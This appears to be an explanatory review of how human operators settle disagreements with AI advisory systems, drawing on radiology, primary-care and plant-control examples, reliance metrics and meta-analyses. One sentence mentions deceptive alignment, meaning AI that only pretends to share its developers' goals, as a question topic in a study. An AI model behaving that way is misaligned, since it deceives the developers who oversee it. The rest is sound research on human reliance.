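# When operators and AI advice disagree: why the advice is accepted or dismissed unchecked, and what leads people to investigate

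## What it means for an operator and an AI advisory to disagree

An AI advisory system gives advice, such as a recommendation, a warning flag, a risk score or a diagnosis, to a person who keeps the final decision. The operator is the person who receives this advice and makes or approves the decision, such as a radiologist reading a scan, an air traffic controller, a nurse or a technician in a chemical plant. One reason to keep an operator in charge is that a person may catch the AI's mistakes. A disagreement is a case where the operator's own judgment and the AI advice point to different decisions, and only in such cases can either correct the other.

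Suppose the pressure reading on a chemical plant's cooling-water line has been climbing for ten minutes. The operator on shift remembers that this sensor drifted last winter and concludes that it is drifting again. The plant's AI advisory instead attributes the rise to a cracked heat-exchanger tube that is letting higher-pressure process fluid into the cooling water. The operator should order a new sensor and carry on if the sensor is drifting, but isolate the exchanger at once if the tube has cracked. The operator could settle the matter by reading a mechanical gauge on the pipe, which works independently of the suspect sensor, or by taking a water sample, which would show contamination. Investigation means making either check before deciding.

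Under this definition, a difference of opinion counts as a disagreement only if it leads to different decisions. If the operator thought a leak slightly possible and the AI put it at 40%, but plant rules required isolation only above 50%, both assessments would mean leaving the exchanger running, so there would be no disagreement. Whether the two disagree can therefore depend on the cut-off. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave veterinary radiologists an AI tool that scored the likelihood of 33 findings in X-rays of dogs and flagged a finding only at 60% or more. A radiologist who reported a finding with a score of 55% disagreed with the tool's verdict, even though the score itself favoured the finding.

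### Three ways to arrange the advice

In the simplest arrangement, the plant operator sees the advice "exchanger leak" beside the rising curve and accepts or rejects it. In the second, the operator first enters a provisional decision ("sensor fault"), then sees the advice and may revise. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls these workflows "AI-first" and "human-first". Fogliato and colleagues built both for their 19 radiologists, who worked for the pet healthcare company Mars. One group saw the AI's scores with each image. The other had to record its diagnoses before clicking a button to reveal the scores.

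In the third arrangement, the AI checks the work in the background and alerts the operator only when it finds a problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, adopted this arrangement after trying another. Its first AI adviser, introduced in early 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In the rest, the clinician and the model may well have disagreed without anyone finding out. In January 2025 Penda replaced it with a version that reviews the record whenever the clinician finishes a section and moves on. A green mark means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing, though the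 decision stays with the clinician.

Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but testing showed that by then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back.

A single product can mix the arrangements. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied a system used at 12 German screening sites. The system gave its advice first for the scans it rated least suspicious, tagging them "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the scans it rated most suspicious, it showed nothing until the radiologist had read the scan as unsuspicious, then raised an alert, marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 of the 260,739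 examinations in the AI group, or 0.9%. Each alert was an open disagreement, because the radiologist had already recorded a judgment.

### The possible outcomes

With only two answers available, a disagreement means that exactly one side is right. The operator then either follows the advice or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. Cases where both sides start from the same answer add four more. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, set out all eight combinations in their review of how researchers measure reliance on AI. Fitted to the plant, they look like this:

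| Operator's first judgment | AI advice | Advice followed? | In the plant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Yes | There is a leak; the operator drops the sensor theory and isolates the exchanger | Right advice accepted |
| Wrong | Right | No | There is a leak; the operator orders a new sensor | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | The sensor is faulty; the operator shuts off a sound exchanger | Over-reliance |
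| Right | Wrong | No | The sensor is faulty; the operator replaces it | Wrong advice rejected |
| Right | Right | Yes | Both suspect a leak and there is one; the operator isolates the exchanger | Agreement, correct |
| Right | Right | No | Both suspect a leak and there is one; the operator has second thoughts and blames the sensor | Under-reliance, without a disagreement |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | Both blame the sensor while the exchanger leaks | Over-reliance, without a disagreement |
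| Wrong | Wrong | No | Both blame the sensor; the operator looks again and finds the leak | Wrong advice rejected |

Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Researchers differ on whether to count cases where the operator's first judgment already matched the advice. An older scoring method looks only at the advice and the final decision, so an operator who wrongly blamed the sensor before the AI did the same counts as over-relying. A newer method, which Raees and Papangelis trace to a 2023 proposal by Schemmer and colleagues, leaves these cases out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when the first judgment and the advice coincide, nobody can infer from the final decision whether the person relied on the AI.

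*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds the same restriction into a formula. The level of reliance is

γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H),

where a is the final decision, y_AI the AI's recommendation and y_H the human one. In words, γ is the probability that the decision-maker goes with the AI, given that the two recommendations differ. It measures readiness to follow advice and leaves open whether the following was wise. For that, researchers split the disagreements by who was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people who started out wrong switched to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share in which people who started out right held out against wrong advice.

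An operator who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one who never follows it scores the reverse. An operator who decides by coin toss scores 50% on both. In each of these cases the two scores add up to 100%, and a higher sum indicates discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) applied the measures to 46 physicians who answered clinical questions alone and then with a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind AI chatbots. The physicians scored 64.3% and 64.6%, meaning they took up about 64% of the corrections they needed and gave way to about 35% of the wrong answers they could have resisted. Their scores add up to 128.9% out of a possible 200%, so they had some discrimination but considerable room to improve.

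Real cases may not fit the table for two reasons. First, there may be more than two possible answers. If a stuck valve downstream is raising the pressure, the operator and the AI disagree and both are wrong. Second, people sometimes follow only part of the advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Penda's background checker in which an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the checker's red alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. A count with only "followed" and "not followed" would have no accurate category for the partly followed cases, which are more than half of the total.

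The table also doesn't show whether the operator investigated. An operator who isolates the exchanger because the mechanical gauge confirmed the pressure is counted in the same row as one who does so because the screen displayed "leak", although the first would probably have caught a false alarm and the second would not. Outcome figures alone cannot separate these cases, so researchers have to observe whether operators check.

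### Disagreements that nobody notices

Suppose the plant uses the advice-first arrangement. The operator glances at the curve and the words "exchanger leak" together and doesn't think of last winter's trouble with the sensor. Without the advice, the operator would have said "sensor fault". Instead, the operator forms no separate judgment, feels no conflict and isolates a sound exchanger. The operator doesn't notice the disagreement between the advice and what they would have concluded alone, and the plant's log doesn't record it.

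Anchoring is the pull that an early piece of information exerts on a later judgment. Fogliato and colleagues found signs of it among radiologists. Those who saw the AI's scores from the start agreed with the AI more often than those who recorded a diagnosis first, whether the AI was right or wrong. Since both groups read the same 40 images, part of the gap probably consists of disagreements that disappeared before anyone noticed them. The gap doesn't measure how many there were, because the radiologists who judged first rarely revised a diagnosis, and some of their extra disagreement may be reluctance to change an answer. No arrangement can show both an operator's independent judgment and how the operator treats it after seeing the advice without influencing one or the other.

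This is why experimenters usually make people answer before they see the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure of this kind, because measuring appropriate reliance requires a first judgment to compare with. A workplace that shows the advice first has no record of that judgment, so its acceptance rate combines people who agreed all along, people who gave up their own view, and people who never had one.

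When an AI checks the operator's work in the background, disagreements can go unnoticed in a different way. The operator does form a judgment, and an alert makes the conflict clear. Without an alert, the operator may assume the AI agrees, although it may have missed the problem or scored it below the threshold for an alert.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Researchers in aviation and process control encountered these problems long before current AI systems. In 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew let it drift off course. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that might have helped them. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called these two failures misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting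 or under-using automation, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. They used a third term, abuse, for the practice of designers and managers automating a task without considering what is left for the human to do.

Disuse is somewhat broader than under-reliance, which requires that the operator rejected a particular piece of correct advice. A plant operator who mutes the leak advisory for a whole night shift disuses it even if it would have issued no advice during that shift.

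At about the same time, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka were studying what they named automation bias, the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search for evidence. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, distinguishes two errors that result from it. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated directive without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. The plant operator who isolates the exchanger on the AI's advice without looking at the gauge commits an error of commission if the advice is wrong. If the AI gives no warning of a real leak and the operator overlooks the rising curve, the operator commits an error of omission.

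Their laboratory task was a simplified flight simulation in which students tracked a target, watched gauges and passed waypoints on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that prompted them. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong directive, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

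One of Skitka's later scenarios resembles the case of the leaking exchanger. A computer in a nuclear plant reports a coolant failure and recommends a shutdown, while the gauges look normal. The students read both accounts side by side, along with the reliability of each, and showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka took this as a sign that commission errors arise mostly because people do not look at the other evidence, rather than because they look and discount it. Reading a scenario is very different from working in a control room, but the distinction matters for any remedy because it suggests that people who are led to look at the other evidence may judge it quite sensibly.

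Later writers have broadened the term. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University policy brief, defines automation bias as any tendency of an individual to over-rely on an automated system. This definition leaves out the operator's failure to search for information. The narrower sense is more useful for disagreements, because an operator can also follow wrong advice after a careful check that happened to mislead. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) uses a related term, automation complacency, for poor monitoring of automation when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

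The corresponding tendency for disuse is algorithm aversion, in which people discount advice because a machine gave it, especially after they have seen the machine err. It is one of several causes of under-reliance. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) found that people also reject good advice when they misjudge their own competence, which can happen without any dislike of machines.

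### From alarms to general-purpose advisers

The aid in the flight simulation could announce a handful of events, and the gauge that showed whether it was right was on the same screen. Many workplace decision aids were nearly as narrow. Before its AI adviser, Penda used a rule-based system whose decision trees reminded clinicians what to do for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that this system, along with other quality work, raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But it offered little help outside the conditions it covered. Its successor runs on a general-purpose language model, prompted with information about the clinics and a summary of the guidelines. The model responds to whatever the clinician has written with a severity color, a reason and an action to consider.

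Agweyu and colleagues similarly write that rule-based tools suffered from rigid logic and heavy data entry, whereas language models can work with free text, carry on something like a conversation and fit their recommendations to an unusual patient, but can also produce false content. When a language model's advice conflicts with the operator's view, the advice comes with an argument. The physicians in the 2026 study received answers with cited sources and judged whether each source supported the answer. An old alarm gave its operator no argument or sources to weigh. The argument may help the operator find a flaw in the advice or in their own view, but the reasons given for a wrong answer can read just as well as those for a right one.

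An adviser's breadth also makes it harder to judge. An operator who has worked with a pressure alarm for a year has some idea how often it gives a false alarm. A general-purpose adviser may be good at one kind of question and poor at another, so experience with it transfers less well. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information from language models, found that people develop trust in the system as a whole but decide whether to rely on it one task at a time. Telling participants about the risks changed how much they trusted the models but did not make them more confident about when to rely on one.

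## What a disagreement says about who is right

Before the operator in the cooling-water example reads the gauge, past cases already give some idea of whether the sensor or the exchanger is at fault. Suppose the plant has records of many earlier pressure alarms and later learned the cause of each one. Call the share of cases in which the AI was right pA, the share in which the operator was right pH, and the share in which both were right c. The AI alone was then right in pA − c of the cases, and the operator alone in pH − c. In a yes-or-no decision these cases make up all the disagreements, so the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement is

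P(AI right | disagreement) = (pA − c) / (pA + pH − 2c).

If the AI and the operator make their errors independently, c equals pA × pH. For example, if the AI is right 90% of the time and the operator 80%, both are right in 72% of cases, only the AI in 18% and only the operator in 8%. They disagree in 26% of cases, and the AI is right in 69% of those (18 out of 26). If the AI is right 98% of the time, it is right in 92% of disagreements. The table gives the counts per 1,000 cases for the same operator.

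| AI accuracy | Disagreements | AI right | Operator right | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440 | 120 | 320 | 27% |
| 80% | 320 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 90% | 260 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 98% | 212 | 196 | 16 | 92% |
| 99% | 206 | 198 | 8 | 96% |

Disagreements remain common as the AI improves. Even a perfect AI would disagree with this operator in 200 cases out of 1,000, because the operator is wrong that often. But the number of AI errors the operator could catch falls from 80 when the AI is 90% accurate to 8 when it is 99% accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which compared people and AI on several sets of questions, likewise found relatively few cases in which a person could have corrected the AI.

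Real counts can come close to the formula. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven experiments in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw AI advice and then decided. In one, 12 radiologists judging knee MRI scans were right 76% of the time before seeing the AI's advice, and the AI was right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, the AI should be right in 56% of disagreements. It was right in 284 of 507, also 56%. However, the AI was simulated, and a simulated AI probably shares fewer of the radiologists' errors than one trained on radiologists' past readings would.

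### Shared errors, rare conditions and unusual cases

An operator and an AI that look at the same pressure curve will often misread it together. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, write the chance that both are wrong as

eA·eH + ρ·√(eA(1 − eA)·eH(1 − eH)),

where eA and eH are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.41 between panels of three people and an AI model answering questions about AI safety, and 0.60 between two AI models. With a correlation of 0.41 in the plant, both sides would be wrong in 7% of cases instead of 2%. Disagreements would fall from 26% to 16% of cases, and the AI would be right in 81% of them instead of 69%.

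The AI's share rises because the proportion of cases only the AI gets right always exceeds the proportion only the operator gets right by pA − pH. More overlap in their errors lowers both proportions by the same amount, which reduces the smaller one by a larger percentage. If the two are equally accurate, the share stays at 50%. Shared errors produce no disagreement, so nothing prompts anyone to look for them. How much human and AI errors overlap depends on the task. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, people and machines made systematically different errors, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*.

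When a question has more than two possible answers, the operator and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose a hard case has many possible diagnoses, the AI is right 60% of the time and the doctor 50%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They disagree in 70% of cases. The AI is right in 43% of those, the doctor in 29%, and neither in the remaining 29%. When they disagree, the AI is more likely than the doctor to be right, but it is wrong more often than not, and the doctor would do well to consider a third diagnosis.

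Rare conditions make the simple figure more misleading, because it averages two very different kinds of disagreement. Suppose that only 1 pressure alarm in 100 comes from a leak, and that the AI is right 90% of the time and the operator 80%, whether or not there is a leak. In 100,000 alarms, the AI will report a leak against the operator's judgment 8,100 times, and it will be right in only 180 of those cases, or 2%. When the operator suspects a leak and the AI does not, the AI is right 99.6% of the time. Across both kinds of disagreement the AI is right 69% of the time, so an operator who knew only that average would greatly overestimate the chance that a disputed leak warning is correct.

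The record can also mislead when a case differs from the ones it covers. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Similarly, the plant operator may know that a contractor worked on the sensor this morning, information the AI lacks. If the AI is right in only 60% of alarms after such work and the operator in 80%, the share of disagreements in which the AI is right falls to 27%.

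A case seeming odd is a weaker reason to overrule the AI, since odd cases are hard for people too. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike those the AI had trained on. It helps to keep separate records for different kinds of case. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people were often right where the model was wrong on questions about deceptive alignment (AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals), while the reverse was often true on questions about bias and fairness.

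### When a check is worth its cost

Without investigating, the best an operator can do is side with whoever is more likely to be right. If q is the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement, this default is right with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. Suppose that after a check the operator decides correctly with probability r, that a wrong decision costs L and that the check costs k. Then the check pays if

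(r − max(q, 1 − q)) × L > k.

Suppose a wrong decision costs $10,000, and a water sample costs $500, including the delay, and lets the operator decide correctly 95% of the time. If the AI is 90% accurate, it is right in 69% of disagreements. Sampling raises the chance of a correct decision by 26 percentage points, which is worth about $2,600, so the operator should take the sample. If the AI is 98% accurate, it is right in 92% of disagreements. Sampling then adds under 3 points, worth about $250, so the operator should follow the AI without sampling. Checking is most useful when the operator and the AI are equally accurate, because each is then equally likely to be right when they disagree. As an AI that starts out less accurate than the operator improves, checks therefore become more valuable until it matches the operator, and less valuable after that.

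The formula treats both kinds of error as equally costly, but they rarely are. In the rare-leak example, the AI warns, the operator disagrees and the chance of a leak is about 2%. If a missed leak costs $1 million and a needless isolation costs $20,000, ignoring the warning costs $22,200 on average and isolating costs $19,600. Isolating is therefore the cheaper default, even though the AI is almost certainly wrong. A reading that settled the matter would save $19,600 on average, so it is worth walking across the plant to check nearly any gauge.

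### Weighing a check against the track record

How well the operator decides after a check depends on how they use the result. Suppose the only gauge within reach is old and gives the right answer 85% of the time. If the AI is 98% accurate, an operator who lets the gauge decide every disagreement will be right in 85% of them. An operator who follows the AI without checking the gauge will be right in 92% of them, with less effort.

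The AI's record still matters after the operator checks the gauge. Before the check, the odds that the AI is right are 196 to 16, or about 12 to 1. A reading that points to a sensor fault is 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, times as likely if the sensor is faulty as if the exchanger leaks. Dividing 12.25 by 5.7 gives odds of about 2 to 1 in favor of the AI, so the operator should still isolate the exchanger. If the AI is right only 90% of the time overall, the odds start at 2.25 to 1. The same reading then makes the operator more likely to be right than the AI, and consulting the gauge raises accuracy in disagreements from 69% to 85%.

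An operator who starts from the record and weighs the new evidence correctly cannot do worse, on average, than one who defers. If the evidence is too weak to change the decision, the operator makes the same choice as before and loses only the time and effort spent checking. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that information never has negative value to someone who uses it optimally, because that person can always ignore it. The argument assumes that the record fits the current case.

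It also assumes that the operator does not count the same evidence twice. With the AI at 90% and the operator at 80%, dividing the AI's odds of 9 to 1 by the operator's 4 to 1 gives odds of 2.25 to 1 that the AI is right, or a 69% chance. If the operator looks at the pressure curve again, forms the same impression and treats it as new evidence, the odds are divided by 4 again. The AI's chance of being right then appears to be 36% when it is still 69%, and the operator sticks to the sensor theory. The mechanical gauge is useful because it does not depend on the curve.

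Amin and colleagues study a related error, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent of what they know, although both draw on the same facts. In their model, when the overlap is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes a person's decisions worse than no advice would. They also find that if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, letting the AI decide alone eventually produces the smallest losses. For an operator who weighs the record, a more accurate AI changes which checks are worth making. At an AI accuracy of 98%, a gauge that is right 85% of the time can no longer change a decision when both errors cost the same, but a laboratory test that is nearly always right still can. If an error costs $1 million, the remaining 8% chance that the AI is wrong when the two disagree justifies spending tens of thousands of dollars on that test.

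### Measuring how people settle disagreements

When the advice is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice. Among the measures collected by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, it appears as the distance a person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = |final − initial| / |advice − initial|.

An operator who puts the chance of a leak at 10%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 35% has a weight of advice of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the operator ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. In a yes-or-no decision, only 0 and 1 are possible, and the average over disagreements is the level of reliance γ. It does not show whether switching was wise.

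The same is true of the most obvious figure a workplace could collect, the share of AI recommendations that people follow. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, divide that share into right and wrong advice followed, and do the same for overrides. Only right advice followed and wrong advice overridden count towards correct decisions. Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 cases and three operators each follow it 70 times:

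| Operator | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells right from wrong perfectly | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Follows at random | 49 | 21 | 9 | 21 | 58 |
| Overrides only right advice | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 40 |

An operator who follows an AI as often as it is right may still be relying on it poorly. All three operators follow a 70% accurate AI exactly 70% of the time, but the second and third would do better to follow every recommendation. A rise in an operator's accuracy can also mislead, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out. If a new display led the random follower to accept 90% of the advice instead of 70%, accuracy would rise from 58% to 66% even though the operator had become no better at spotting errors.

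Two measures avoid this problem. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of right advice that people accept when they disagree with the AI, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of wrong advice they reject. Both can be calculated from the counts in Campagner and colleagues, and the table includes four of that paper's seven studies. The last column shows the result of always siding with whichever was right more often, which was the AI in the first two studies and the clinicians in the other two.

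| Study | Disagreements | RAIR | RSR | Settled correctly | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 507 | 16% | 91% | 49% | 56% |
| Heart ECG | 256 | 41% | 86% | 55% | 68% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 2,572 | 77% | 64% | 69% | 58% |
| Spinal X-ray | 97 | 81% | 90% | 86% | 52% |

The MRI radiologists' two scores add up to 107%, so they had a little ability to tell right advice from wrong. Yet they settled fewer disagreements correctly than they would have by flipping a coin, because they nearly always kept their own answer and the AI was right more often than they were. The scores therefore need to be read together with q, because the share of disagreements settled correctly is q × RAIR + (1 − q) × RSR. Raees and Papangelis list a measure that gives this share directly, accuracy with initial disagreement, but only 5 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used it.

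Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, separates the radiologists' two problems. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice. Let H be the share of right advice that people follow in disagreements, which equals RAIR, and F the share of wrong advice that they follow, which equals 1 − RSR. Then

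discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F),

response bias = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often. A positive bias means a general reluctance to follow advice, and a negative one a general readiness. The MRI radiologists had a d′ of 0.33 and a bias of 1.15, so they discriminated poorly and were very reluctant. The colorectal endoscopists had a d′ of 1.08 and a bias of −0.19. Across ten sets of data, Berger and colleagues found too little discrimination and, overall, too much reluctance.

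How readily a person should follow an AI's advice depends on how often the AI is right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for how strong the evidence of an AI error must be before a person should correct it. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the required strength equals the ratio of right advice to wrong advice. In the plant's disagreements, that ratio is 2.25 when the AI is 90% accurate and 12.25 when it is 98% accurate, so the old gauge was strong enough evidence to overturn the AI's advice at 90% but not at 98%. If letting an AI error through is ten times as bad as correcting sound advice, the threshold at 98% drops to about 1.2, and the old gauge is strong enough there too.

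As the AI gets better, people who do not adjust how readily they follow its advice will fall further short of the accuracy they could reach. Suppose an operator who is right 80% of the time alone accepts 70% of the AI's right advice and rejects 70% of its wrong advice when the two disagree. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the operator ends up right in 90.2% of all cases, just above the AI alone. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the same habits give 93.2%, almost 5 points below the AI alone. An operator who was equally able to tell right advice from wrong but followed advice more readily, accepting 97% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice, would reach 97.7%.

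### Whether people with AI beat the better of the two

Campagner and colleagues show that if people never change an answer on which they and the AI agree, a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone only if two conditions hold. When the final decision goes against the AI, the AI must usually be wrong, and when it goes against the person's first answer, that answer must usually be wrong. Their more general condition allows for some changes to agreed answers. In three of the seven studies, clinicians with AI were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone. In the other four they were not, because clinicians who overrode the AI were wrong more often than right. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes human correction, but their counts suggest a simpler explanation, that clinicians deferred too little. In those four studies,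 clinicians resisted 85% to 91% of the wrong advice but took up only 16% to 41% of the right advice.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared people working with AI to people and AI working alone, across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The loss appeared in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). Tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could be due to chance.

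When people were better alone than the AI, the combination of the two outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, and people with the AI's advice were 69% accurate. In a bird-identification task with the same design and the same AI accuracy, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The formula supports this. If errors were independent, people settled about 86% of their disagreements with the AI correctly in the bird task and about 60% in the review task. Always following the AI would have settled 69% of the review disagreements correctly.

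The average may not hold for every period or design. *Confirmation bias* notes that the loss was no longer clear among the studies from 2022 and 2023. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Those conditions tended to show a small gain (g = 0.12), and conditions without this feedback a small loss (g = −0.17), but the difference is uncertain and no experiment had varied the feedback.

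The newer meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, such as chatbots. AI agents searched the literature, selected the studies and extracted the results, and the authors checked samples. In the October 2026 run, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 420 papers) and worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few measured the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that dividing the task caused the difference.

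The two meta-analyses have hardly any studies in common, so the shortfall is unlikely to be specific to one generation of AI. Its size in any given workplace is much harder to predict, because results varied widely between experiments. A manager also has to know in advance whether the operator or the AI is better at the task, whereas the meta-analyses identify the better one from the results. An average loss can come from accepting wrong advice, dismissing right advice, or both, and the two errors call for different remedies.

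## How wrong advice is accepted without a check

Suppose the cooling-water sensor is drifting, so the AI is wrong to report an exchanger leak. The operator may read "exchanger leak" before studying the curve and take it as the starting point. They may decide they have seen enough and never walk to the mechanical gauge. They may look at the gauge, which reads normal, and not realize what that means. Or they may understand the reading and still give more weight to the red banner on the screen. In each case the operator accepts the wrong advice, but a reminder to read the gauge would help only the operator who had not gone to look.

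The results of most experiments on over-reliance fit several of these explanations. A few experiments recorded what people looked at, and these provide more evidence of how people accepted the advice.

### Advice as the starting point

Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists agreed with the AI more often when they saw its scores first. The evidence for anchoring comes from comparisons like this one. An experiment that shows everyone the advice at the outset can measure how well people do when the advice is wrong, but it can't show whether they would have done better seeing it later.

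In a much-cited breast-screening study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to give the system some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The middle two columns of the table give the results as Sánchez reports them in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), and the last column shows what they imply for all 40 mammograms.

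| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Anyone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The two less experienced groups did worse because they rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

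Inexperienced readers rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Anyone who believed both ratings should usually have sided with the AI. The results therefore fit deliberate deference or a hasty look at the image as well as they fit anchoring. The experiment did not record where the radiologists looked, and a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, RSNA (2023), mentions eye tracking only as a planned next step.

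In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents first rated mammograms alone and then again with AI. The AI changed the final category in only 9.7% of readings, though it changed the residents' confidence in 19.2%. When only their confidence changed, residents mostly attributed this to trust in the AI and seldom to a second look at the image. Anchoring on one's own first answer would produce this small number of changed categories, but the study had no group that saw the AI first, so it can't show how much the order mattered.

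### A search that narrows or stops early

The most detailed record of what people check comes from a simulated control room. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a space capsule. When a part such as a valve or sensor failed, an alarm came on and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. Tank levels, flow readings and history graphs stayed hidden until the student clicked on one, which opened it for ten seconds. The log therefore recorded everything each student opened before deciding.

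Fourteen students worked without an aid. The other 42 had one that named the cause of each fault. The researchers warned them that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then wrong once. Of the 42 students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Among the 14 without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the fault itself was not hard to identify. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, made a similar comparison in a task where people looked for aircraft on conflicting courses. They also made more errors when the aid was wrong than when they had no aid.

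Seven of the 18 students had left out at least one reading they needed, which fits the classic description of automation bias. But the students as a group had not been careless. While the aid was still giving correct diagnoses, they opened 93.5% of the readings strictly needed to confirm each one. The readings they dropped over time were useful but not essential, so dropping them may simply have been efficient.

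Students skipped more checks when checking took more work. They made 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and watch how it responded. Students whose aid would carry out the repair once they approved it skipped that extra step most often. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify.

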